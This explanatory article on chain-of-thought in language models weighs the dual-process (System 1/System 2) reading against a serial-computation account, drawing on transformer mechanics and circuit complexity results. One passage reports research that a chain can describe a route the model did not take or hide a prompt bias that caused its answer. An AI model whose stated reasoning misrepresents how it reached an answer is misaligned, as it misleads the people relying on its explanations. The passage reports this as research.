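# Chain of thought: added serial computation or a second cognitive system

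## Forward passes, chains of thought and dual-process theory

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a large language model writes before it gives its answer, such as the working of a sum or a list of cases to check. Models that write this text solve many problems that they get wrong when they have to answer immediately. A popular explanation draws on dual-process theory in psychology, which divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind, and likens the chain to the slow kind. Other researchers explain the same gains by the mechanics of text generation alone.

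### How a model produces one token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris".

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) describes the transformer, the standard design for LLMs. The model first turns each of the $T$ tokens in the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass up through a stack of $L$ layers, each of which takes in $T$ vectors and outputs $T$ new ones. Inside a layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network then transforms each position's vector separately.

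Attention at position $t$ works by lookup. The layer computes a query from the vector at that position, and a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including $t$. It compares the query with each key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Leaving out a scaling factor, the result is

$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r)}.$$

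In "the cup broke because it fell", the position of "it" might put most of its weight on "cup", and the vector at "it" would then carry information about the cup. The sum runs only over $s \le t$, so no position uses text that comes after it. The layer adds the result to its input vector, so each layer modifies what the layers below it produced.

After the last layer the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in the vocabulary, and it converts the scores to probabilities. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software draws that token from the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the text that is now one token longer. (In practice it stores the keys and values of the earlier tokens so as not to compute them twice. This saves time and leaves the result the same.)

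A model that answers a yes-or-no question with a single token uses one forward pass. If it first writes 500 tokens of working, it uses 501 passes, one for each token of the chain and one for the answer, and the last pass can attend to the whole chain. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that generating $T$ tokens sends the input through $T$ passes in sequence. A longer question makes each pass wider but adds no layers, whereas each generated token adds a pass and so lengthens the computation. Tasks vary greatly in how much they need the extra length.

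### From a way of prompting to a trained habit

Researchers had models write out intermediate steps before the practice was called chain of thought. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey, traces the idea to Nye and colleagues, who called the steps "scratchpads" and used them mostly for programs. The present name came from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google. Their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They obtained such chains by changing the prompt, without any further training.

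Prompts at the time usually showed the model a few questions with their answers, then a new question. Wei and colleagues added the intermediate steps between each question and its answer. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the steps are 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

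Eight such examples were enough to give PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the best result then known on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The gains were larger on harder problems. The largest models more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K, but gained very little or even got worse on problems that take a single step. Models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with no chain. When the Google group put the working after the answer in the examples, accuracy fell back to about the level of ordinary prompting. This is expected, since the forward pass that produces the answer cannot use tokens that have not been generated yet.

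In 2022 users still had to ask for a chain of thought, though a phrase as short as "Let's think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues tried that year, could be enough. Developers have since trained reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before they answer, so users no longer have to ask. OpenAI's o1 made these models widely known in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with a model whose training it described in detail.

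That description, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is worth following because the procedure contains so little instruction about how to reason. DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and a template that asks for the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic the model wrote 16 responses. A rule-based check, such as comparing a number or running code against test cases, gave a reward for a correct answer, and a second reward went to responses that used the markers properly. Nothing in the reward concerned the content of the reasoning or its length. The training algorithm then scored each response against its group,

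$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

and adjusted the model so that responses with a high score became more probable. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 use the markers, a correct one scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6.

With this training, the responses of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It began to check earlier steps and change its approach within its chains, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The DeepSeek team called this an "aha moment" and described the growth in length as an increase in "thinking time". The chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the more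 readable DeepSeek-R1, the company trained the same base model in several stages, starting with examples written in a conversational style.

### Dual-process theory

Terms such as "thinking time" evoke dual-process theory, which is decades older than language models. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, describe its common core as the idea that people reason in two ways, a fast and intuitive one called Type 1 and a slow and deliberate one called Type 2. Many theorists now distinguish the two by their use of working memory, which holds a few items while a person does something with them. Type 1 processing is automatic and doesn't need working memory. Type 2 processing depends on it, which is why it is slow and why a person can do only a little of it at a time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the two types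 as System 1 and System 2 in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), although theorists disagree over whether they belong to separate mental systems or are two uses of one.

The standard illustration is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, because $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs $x$, the bat costs $x + 1.00$, so $2x + 1.00 = 1.10$ and $x = 0.05$, or 5 cents. Psychologists call the attractive wrong answer a lure. In the textbook account, Type 1 processing produces the lure, and people who answer correctly have used Type 2 processing to check it and work out the correct price.

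Part of the evidence comes from experiments with time limits. If Type 2 processing is slow, a deadline should cut it short and leave people relying on Type 1. Prystawski and Goodman cite studies of syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, in which people under time pressure relied more on whether the conclusion was plausible and less on whether it followed. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion, the kind that hurried readers tend to accept.

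Beucler and De Nys (2026) argue in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)* that the textbook account is also too simple. In their view, intuition can sometimes be sound, more deliberation does not always help, and better reasoners have better intuitions to begin with. If so, anyone applying the theory to machines cannot assume that fast processing gives wrong answers, and an error made quickly is weak evidence about which kind of processing produced it.

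### System 1 and System 2 as words for language models

A model that answers "10 cents" in one pass and "5 cents" after half a page of algebra would look very much like Kahneman's hurried and careful reasoners, which helps explain why the theory appealed to people who work on language models. The resemblance extends beyond a single puzzle. Prystawski and Goodman point to work in which language models, like people, leaned towards believable conclusions. They also point to findings that chains of thought help on tasks where people need to deliberate, such as mathematics and logic, and hurt on tasks where deliberation makes people worse.

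*From System 1 to System 2*, a survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest statement of the analogy. It holds that ordinary language models such as GPT-4o work much as System 1 does, making fast, heuristic decisions, and fall short on problems that need careful analysis, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are designed to emulate the slower reasoning of System 2. As evidence, Li and colleagues point to phrases like "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively" in the output of the OpenAI models, which they interpret as verification steps. Their argument rests on how the models behave and what their chains look like, and does not identify a part of the network that is active in one kind of processing and idle in the other.

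Technical papers have taken up the vocabulary, usually in their opening pages. Jang and colleagues write of models "evolving from fast, intuitive System 1 processing" towards slower and more deliberate reasoning, but their experiments test the effect of meaningless extra tokens in a prompt. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, take the terms more literally. They cite the survey by Li and colleagues, note that neuroscientists link deliberate control and habit to partly distinct circuits, and ask whether a language model's reasoning should happen in a separate module. Their experiments couple one network that predicts text with a second that sends it messages, so they use "two systems" to propose a way to build a model. Most other papers use the phrase to describe existing models, which have one network.

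By September 2026, the start-up TypeSafe AI had launched a model called Jev, which its founder Diogo Almeida, formerly of OpenAI, presented as the company's first "System One Model". *What is Jev* (Kumari, 2026) notes that the label comes from Kahneman. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) explains that Jev writes no free text. A programmer supplies data and a set of questions with fixed possible answers, and the model returns probabilities for all the answers in parallel. For example, it could give the probability that a customer's message is a refund request, and the program would act on that probability. Almeida puts the response time at 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models. These are the company's own figures, as are the claims of up to 194 times the speed at 1/445 of the cost that *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*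 (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relayed. The company intends such models to make quick decisions inside software while larger models handle complex tasks.

He and colleagues also call Jev a System One model, with a reference to Kahneman, but their definition doesn't depend on psychology. They treat Jev as a transformer that answers in one pass, or equivalently as a reasoning model with an empty chain. Jev therefore fits both ways of talking about chains.

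On the dual-process reading, answering immediately and answering after a chain of thought are two kinds of processing, related as Type 1 and Type 2 processing are in people. On the serial-computation account, a chain of thought adds more forward passes of the same network, one after another, without involving a separate system.

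## The argument that every token gets the same computation

Critics of the dual-process reading infer from the way a transformer generates text that a chain cannot bring a second system into play. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A transformer computes every token with the same weights and the same fixed sequence of layers.
2. An immediate answer and an answer after a chain differ only in the number of forward passes and in the text that those passes read.
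3. A distinct cognitive system requires a difference in the kind of processing. A difference in amount is not enough.
4. So a chain adds computation and does not add a system.

The first two premises are easy to write down. Let $x$ be the question and $f_\theta$ the forward pass with weights $\theta$. A model that answers immediately draws its answer $y$ from $f_\theta(x)$. A model that first writes a chain of $n$ tokens computes

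$$z_{i+1} \sim f_\theta(x, z_1, \dots, z_i) \quad (i = 0, \dots, n-1), \qquad y \sim f_\theta(x, z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

The function and its weights are the same throughout, and only the list of inputs grows.

### Who has made it

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that language models have only System 1. As the online notes *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* summarise him, each token takes roughly one forward pass however hard the problem is. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar point in an interview the next spring. According to the summary in Lex Clips' *Can LLMs reason?* (2024), he objected that the computation per token is constant regardless of the question's complexity.

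Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) apply this objection to chains of thought in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. They argue that a person puts more effort into some reasoning steps than others, but a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, so one step that gets too little can spoil the whole chain. They also object that a chain is a procedure applied to tokens from outside the architecture. *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (2024) contains an earlier form of both points. Gladstone and colleagues promote a rival design, which improves each prediction repeatedly until its score settles. Their first objection assumes that a reasoning step is a single token, but in an ordinary chain a hard step can take a hundred tokens and an easy one five, so the effort per step does vary.

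These critics conclude that current models lack a System 2 and would need a new architecture to have one. Others conclude that the psychological terms add nothing to the explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) uses the terms in the usual way, but then says that a chain only lengthens the path of tokens from the prompt to the answer, and that this may make the correct answer more probable whatever one believes about human cognition.

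Under the heading "The System 2 that is not there", Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that the step-by-step text is just more generation, because it comes from the same generator as the answer. They grant that it helps by holding intermediate results where the model can attend to them. But they deny that it checks anything, since a chain can describe a route the model didn't take, or justify an answer caused by a bias in the prompt without mentioning that bias.

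Chuma and colleagues offer this part of their paper as interpretive conjecture. It adds the requirement that a System 2 must check System 1, which is not in the numbered premises. A shared generator also probably does not rule out checking. A person who proofreads her own letter uses the same brain that wrote it, and she still finds mistakes.

### Do all tokens get the same weights and layers?

Even in a standard transformer, tokens do not all get exactly the same computation, because the work per token grows with the length of the text. If a model immediately answers a 100-token question, attention at the last position compares each query with 100 keys. After a 500-token chain of thought, it compares each query with 600. The number of layers stays the same, and the difficulty of the question has no direct effect on the work per token.

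Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious exception, because they use different weights for different tokens. Some of their layers hold many alternative small networks, called experts, and a trained router picks a few of them for each token. If $u$ is the vector at some position, the layer outputs

$$h(u) = \sum_{i \in K(u)} g_i(u)\, E_i(u),$$

where $E_i$ is an expert, $K(u)$ is the small set that the router picks, and $g_i(u)$ is the weight it gives to each. Two neighbouring words can pass through different experts. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model described above, is built this way and has 256 experts to choose from.

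The routing in mixture-of-experts models might be a place to look for a second system inside one network. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reports that different experts in R1 serve different reasoning processes. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) looks for "cognitive experts", whose activity tends to coincide with the markers that open and close a chain of thought.

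The best defence of the argument is that the router is part of the function. The weights $\theta$ include all the experts and the rule for choosing among them, and the model applies this rule to every token, whether or not it is in a chain of thought. Specialisation alone is also weak evidence for a second system, since an expert that handles geography is not a cognitive system. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, add that the experts of such a model share one representational space. They compare this with global workspace theory, an account of conscious thought in which selected content enters a limited-capacity store and is then broadcast to separate specialist modules. A mixture of experts has specialists but no such store.

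The premise still needs rewording, from "the same weights" to "the same pool of weights and the same rule for drawing on it". The reworded premise would be much less interesting if some experts were active only during chains of thought and did a distinct kind of work there. An expert becoming active at a marker doesn't show this, because the expert may simply process markers.

Looped transformers are an exception to the fixed sequence of layers because they run some layers several times before emitting a token. In the version that *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses, the number of repetitions depends on the question and the text so far, so one token can take much more computation than another. The loop reuses the same weights, so it adds steps without adding a module. The argument's conclusion still holds, but equal computation for every token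 is a feature of the usual design, not of all language models.

Some products also contain more than one model. According to *Exstill* (2026), GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or to a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. Such a product does have two modules, and the critic should admit it. The argument then applies to each model separately, because each computes all its tokens in the same way. This arrangement is a vendor's choice, so it would be odd to draw a conclusion about machine cognition from it. Google built Gemini 2.5 as one hybrid model whose scores rise with its thinking budget, and OpenAI offers reasoning effort as a setting that runs from none to max.

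### Several chains in parallel

Software can also run one model several times on the same question and keep the best or most common answer. This adds a lot of computation, but little of it is serial.

Ten chains of 500 tokens, each followed by a one-token answer, take 5,010 forward passes. Passes in one chain don't depend on passes in another, so the longest sequence of dependent passes is 501. A single chain of 5,000 tokens takes about as many passes, but each depends on the one before.

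Whether the extra chains help depends on the task. If each chain has an independent chance $p$ of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of $N$ chains reaches it is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $N = 10$ this is about 97%. The right answer must still be picked out, either by a vote, which works if the wrong answers differ from one another, or by a verifier that scores each candidate. Now suppose a problem takes 2,000 sequential steps, at one token per step. The long chain can finish it, but each short chain stops a quarter of the way through and has to guess. Then $p$ is just the accuracy of a guess, and on a yes-or-no question a vote among ten guesses is no more accurate than one.

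He and colleagues also classify filler tokens, meaningless text before the answer, as adding width but no depth, because the model computes on all of them within one pass. The argument's conclusion that a chain "adds computation" is therefore too loose for the serial-computation account, which concerns the length of the longest sequence of dependent steps and so treats ten short chains as very different from one long one.

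Parallel chains also fit the dual-process reading poorly, since ten people who each spend a minute on a problem and then vote have not deliberated for ten minutes. Developers have often trained the verifier as a separate model, which again gives the product a second module. Gladstone and colleagues instead use one network both to propose candidates and to score them. Extra candidates help only if the system selects well among them. When the network was trained on little data, choosing among ten candidates was hardly better than choosing between two and sometimes worse, probably because the network gave a good score to a bad candidate. The advantage of ten grew with more training data.

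### What the chain and the training change

The second premise is that only the number of passes and the text they read differ. This wording understates the role of the text, which determines much of what the network does. Attention weights and the activity of every later layer depend on it. With the chain held fixed, $f_\theta(x, z_1, \dots, z_n)$ is a different function of the question from $f_\theta(x)$, even though $\theta$ hasn't changed. One could say the chain selects which of the network's circuits matter.

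Text other than a chain of thought can also have this effect. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* starts from the first premise, that a language model performs the same kind of computation on any input. It looks for deeper and shallower processing within a single pass, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Prompts about personality, or about a person's physical or social situation, shifted the models' preference between the tempting answer and the correct one, even though the models wrote no intermediate steps. The paper describes this evidence as only suggestive.

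The critic can reply that all text affects which circuits a model uses. French text engages parts of the network that Python code does not, but people don't conclude that the model has a separate system for French. The objection would hold only if a chain of thought engaged something distinctive throughout.

The more damaging objection is that the chain may also work as a memory. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) observes that the chain's tokens provide both extra steps and a persistent state that later passes can reuse. The vectors inside a pass are not guaranteed to serve this purpose, but a written "12" stays in the text for every later pass to consult. Type 2 processing is usually identified by its dependence on working memory, so if the chain works as a memory, a difference in "the text those passes read" includes the property that was supposed to distinguish the second system.

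Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, accept that a model produces each word in a single automatic pass through the network, so they call the models System 1 thinkers on the surface. But the model rereads its own words before producing the next one, so the text can serve as an external short-term memory, much as a notepad does for a person. They conclude that chains of thought serve as a System 2 process.

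Their evidence comes from 150 puzzles modelled on the bat-and-ball problem and similar problems. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time. With the added line "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it wrote out its working every time, and tempting answers fell to 29% while correct ones rose to 28%. Other mistakes rose by 28 points, usually because the model planned or carried out the algebra badly. GPT-4, which usually wrote out its working unasked, scored 95%, and still scored 88% when the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer.

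These results fit the notepad and serial-computation accounts equally well. Hagendorff and colleagues assume that a model without a chain cannot do anything like System 2 processing, so they assign every answer without a chain to System 1, including GPT-4's correct ones, which they attribute to well-developed intuition. An experiment that sorts answers this way cannot show that the two categories reflect a real division. The critic can also reply to the notepad account that a person who does long multiplication on paper gains storage, but the paper is not part of her mind. The philosophical paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that thinking out loud is a closer human parallel, because the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. That comparison does not settle the question, because someone who thinks out loud is usually deliberating, but does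 so with the same brain.

Reinforcement learning creates a different difficulty because it changes the weights. The second premise compares two ways of using one trained model, but people often compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model, whose weights $\theta$ are also different. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a study of how well models infer what people believe and want, draws the dual-process line between non-reasoning and reasoning models. Yet in the same study, a non-reasoning model with a simple chain-of-thought prompt could do better than the reasoning models. The weights and the written chain are separate factors, so classifying a model as one type or the other doesn't account for whether it writes a chain.

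The critic replies that training replaces $f_\theta$ with some $f_{\theta'}$, which also computes every token in one way, including the token of an immediate answer. Training adds no component. Gladstone and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning may only make the original model's existing reasoning patterns more probable. Subasioglu and Subasioglu think it does more, because models trained this way deliberate without being prompted to, as "a learned disposition". Such a disposition could amount to a new way of working, even without a new component.

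### From the same function to the same kind of process

Even if the first two premises hold, with the repairs above, the conclusion still depends on what makes two processes different in kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes dual-process theory as the idea that human thought has qualitatively different modes, which supports requiring more than a difference in amount. The guide also reports that the psychologists Keren and Schul challenge the theory, arguing that the supposed marks of the two systems do not always occur together in experiments. A process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. If they are right, speed and quantity are poor evidence of a difference in kind, both for defenders of two systems and for their critics.

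Some researchers drop the demand. Gladstone and colleagues define System 2 thinking as the average relative improvement when a model gets more than the minimum computation,

$$\text{gain} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{P_F - P_{F_0}}{P_{F_0}}\right),$$

where $P_F$ is performance after $F$ evaluations of the network, and $F_0$ is the smallest number of evaluations that gives a valid answer. A model that goes from 40% to 60% correct scores 0.5. By this definition any chain that helps is System 2 thinking, and so are ten parallel samples. They offer it as an umbrella term and don't claim that it captures human deliberation. Whoever adopts it has no quarrel with the serial-computation account beyond the choice of words.

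For those who keep the demand, the weak point is the step from "the same function" to "the same kind of process". A computer processor repeats the same cycle of fetching an instruction, decoding it, carrying it out and storing the result, whether it is sorting a list or playing chess. If a shared elementary step made two processes the same in kind, then sorting, chess and all other software would be one kind of process. Sorting and chess differ in their programs, and a description of the instruction cycle leaves that difference out.

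The comparison with language models is fairly close, since the forward pass corresponds to the cycle and the growing text to the memory. *Understanding LLM Failures* models a language model as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the tokens that later passes read, and cites a construction in which repeated generation can carry out any computation. Karpathy's *Intro to Large Language Models* (2023), a talk for a general audience, describes the model as the core of an operating system, which ties together tools and files in the summary by Willison (*23rd November 2023*, 2023).

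A critic can point out that one forward pass does far more than one instruction, so much of the interesting work may happen within a pass and stay the same from one pass to the next. The critic can make a better reply while granting the whole thought experiment. A processor that sorts ten numbers and then ten thousand runs the same program for longer, and nobody would call the second run a different kind of process. The critic can hold that a chain of thought differs from an immediate answer in the same way, while the dual-process reading needs them to differ more as a chess program differs from a sorting program. The forward pass is the same in either case, so premise 1 cannot decide between the two readings.

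If a shared basic operation ruled out two cognitive systems, people would have only one. Roughly speaking, a neuron adds up the signals that reach it and fires when the total is high enough, both when a driver brakes out of habit and when she works out a new route.

Chuma and colleagues accept that consequence. They follow the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that human reasoning is intuitive inference applied to reasons, and conclude that people may never have had a System 2 either. This is consistent, but it makes an argument about transformers depend on a disputed theory of the human mind, and anyone who believes in human Type 2 processing can reject it.

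The other reply is that brains do have distinct parts for the two jobs. Subasioglu and Subasioglu link deliberate thought to an executive network in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and associative thought to the default mode network, with a third network that switches between them. A transformer has a single stack of layers, so on this view the human and machine cases differ. But Subasioglu and Subasioglu treat dual-process theory as a useful metaphor and the two types of thinking as ends of a spectrum. They also note that other researchers describe the same brain data as a continuous gradient, and that the executive and default mode networks work together when people reflect on their own thinking.

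Separate parts may also matter less than the reply implies. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared their pair of coupled networks with a single network trained with the same number of extra internal steps. The single network narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. They concluded that current two-system designs add computation inefficiently and don't produce a new kind of reasoning, though they think better communication between the two networks might change this.

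The argument therefore succeeds against a literal reading of "second system". A transformer uses the same layers and the same pool of weights to produce a chain of thought as it does to answer immediately, so it has no separate component that could be System 2, unless the vendor has added another model. The argument does not rule out that one network has two modes, as one processor can run two programs. Deciding whether it does requires evidence about what successive passes do, such as a pattern of internal activity that persists through a chain and never appears in immediate answers.

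## Serial depth: what one pass can compute and what written steps add

The serial-computation account rests on the claim that one forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, and that a written chain lifts this limit. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes both parts of the claim precise using an abstract model called a circuit.

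### Circuits, depth and width

A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. Each gate reads some bits and computes one new bit. A circuit's size is its total number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path a signal can take through it. If each gate takes one clock tick and runs as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth is the number of ticks until the answer appears. The width is the number of gates that run in the same tick.

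One circuit handles inputs of one length, so theorists use a family of circuits for each problem, with one circuit for each length $n$, and study how size and depth grow with $n$. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such a family solves with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of $n$. The circuits' gates may take any number of inputs. They include AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which test whether at least $k$, or at most $k$, of their inputs are 1.

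TC⁰ is stronger than it sounds because threshold gates can count. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a circuit can use three gates for each odd $k$. One tests "at least $k$", another tests "at most $k$", and an AND gate combines the two into "exactly $k$". A final OR gate takes these results as inputs. The circuit needs 13 gates for 8 bits and 1,501 for 1,000 bits, but its depth is 3 in both cases. TC⁰ also contains multiplication, division and sorting.

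AC⁰ has the same rules as TC⁰ but no threshold gates, and it provably cannot solve the odd-or-even problem. NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to $\log n$. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

### Eight rotations in order

A regular dodecahedron, a solid with twelve pentagonal faces, has 60 rotations that leave it occupying the same space, counting the one that doesn't move it. Suppose someone lists eight of them, $g_1, \dots, g_8$, and asks which single rotation has the same effect as all eight in order. The order matters, as it does when moving a book: giving it a quarter-turn on the table and then tipping it forward leaves it in a different position from tipping it first and then turning it.

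The obvious procedure keeps a running product, $P_1 = g_1$ and $P_i = P_{i-1}\, g_i$. It takes 7 multiplications, and each needs the result of the one before. But rotations satisfy $(ab)c = a(bc)$, so neighbours can merge in pairs as long as nobody swaps them:

$$\big((g_1 g_2)(g_3 g_4)\big)\,\big((g_5 g_6)(g_7 g_8)\big).$$

With eight rotations, four multiplications can happen at once, then two, then one. That is still 7 multiplications, but in 3 levels. For 1,024 rotations, multiplying one at a time takes 1,023 steps, while multiplying in pairs takes 10 levels. A small fixed circuit can multiply two rotations by looking up the result in a table with 3,600 cells, so the problem lies in NC¹.

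A further shortcut is possible when the order of the turns doesn't affect the result, as with a clock's minute hand that moves in jumps of 6 degrees. The hand also has 60 possible turns, but a circuit can count how often each one occurs and compute the total in constant depth, however long the list. The clock hand's turns and the dodecahedron's 60 rotations appear to need very different depths, even though working through either list one step at a time is much the same exercise.

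A chain of thought that writes $P_1, P_2, \dots, P_8$ does one multiplication per written step, so its length depends on the procedure it follows. Serial depth is a property of the task. It is the smallest number of steps that must follow one another, and here it is at most 3 levels. A long chain is therefore weak evidence that a problem needed many steps in sequence. The chain does need less width than the tree, because each step uses only the last product and the next rotation, while the tree has to work on several partial products at once.

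### Why a forward pass is shallow

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit of constant depth can compute everything that one forward pass computes. They assume that the model stores at most $c \log_2 n$ bits at each position, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. This is enough to record a position in the text or a count of tokens, but not to compress a long text into one vector.

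The proof replaces arithmetic with lookup tables. A function of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible inputs. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $c = 2$, that is 20 bits and about a million inputs. A circuit can give each possible input its own AND gate and then use an OR gate for each output bit. With a layer of NOT gates at the start, the depth is 3 no matter how complicated the function is. Adding up $n$ numbers needs threshold gates and takes some constant depth $a$. Inside one layer of the transformer, the circuit then has to

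1. compare the query at every position with every key (depth 3);
2. add up the scores, so that the weights can sum to one (depth $a$);
3. multiply each value by its weight (depth 3);
4. add up the weighted values (depth $a$);
5. apply the small network at each position (depth 3).

Turning the tokens into vectors at the start takes another 3. For a model with $L$ layers, the total depth is

$$3 + (9 + 2a)\,L.$$

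The circuit's depth does not depend on the prompt length $n$. A longer prompt means more pairs to compare and larger tables, so the circuit gets wider, but a four-layer model has depth $39 + 8a$ on a hundred tokens and on a hundred thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup excludes a model that reads its own earlier output, which is what a chain of thought allows.

They also prove a stricter version, in which one simple program must generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without that condition, each length could have its own unrelated circuit with answers built in, and the class would contain problems that no computer program can solve.

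The result is called the parallelism tradeoff because transformers are fast to train for the same reason they are limited: they process all positions in parallel. Any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. If the standard complexity classes differ as theorists expect, then on large enough inputs a single pass cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly or decide whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent. The theorem does not rule out that a pass handles small cases, because for any fixed input length a large enough circuit can store all the answers.

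The result also depends on the assumed precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that each number has a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware. A single pass then stays within the weaker class AC⁰ and cannot solve the odd-or-even problem for long inputs. Which idealisation is better is not obvious, since $\log_2$ of an input length of 100,000 is about 17 and real models use 16 or 32 bits. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers without a chain learned the odd-or-even problem in 15 of 18 runs, on inputs of up to 256 bits. The more generous assumption describes the models better at those lengths.

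### What chains of growing length add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measure a chain by how its length $t(n)$ grows with the length of the question. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with a chain of that length. They show that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

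$\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve within $t$ steps, up to a constant factor. $\mathsf{SPACE}(s)$ is the set of problems it can solve with $s$ units of memory.

The left-hand inclusion means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine at a rate of one step per token. The proof begins with a simpler machine, an automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. The rotation problem fits this pattern, with the 60 possible running products as the states. Each token in the chain records a state. To write the next token, the model reads the current state from its last token, uses attention to fetch the next input symbol, and looks up the new state in its small network.

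The hard part is getting attention to fetch the right symbol. Attention averages, so it tends to produce fractions such as $x/i$ at position $i$, and the model has to compare fractions with different denominators. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a vector and rescales it to length one. Applied to $(x/i,\, 1/i,\, -x/i,\, -1/i)$, it cancels the $i$ and leaves a vector $\phi_x$ that depends on $x$ alone. The match between two such vectors is

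$$\phi_q \cdot \phi_k = \frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which equals 1 only if $q = k$. For $q = 3$ it is 1 when $k = 3$ and about 0.99 when $k = 2$. The proof assumes an idealised attention that puts all its weight on the best match. For positions 999 and 1,000 the score falls short of 1 by only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, a gap that 32-bit numbers cannot register. Trained models may well find positions in easier ways, but the example shows how far a construction on paper can be from a working network.

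A Turing machine also writes to a tape, so each token of the chain must record the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement for one step. To read a cell, the model attends to the latest token that records a write to that cell.

The right-hand inclusion holds because a machine can, in turn, imitate the transformer by storing only the chain and a little scratch space and recomputing everything else. The imitation also gives a time bound of roughly $(n + t(n))^2$ steps, because the transformer makes $n + t(n)$ passes, each of which attends to at most $n + t(n)$ earlier positions. The results for chains of different lengths are as follows.

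| Length of chain | Tokens if $n = 1{,}000$ | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC⁰ |
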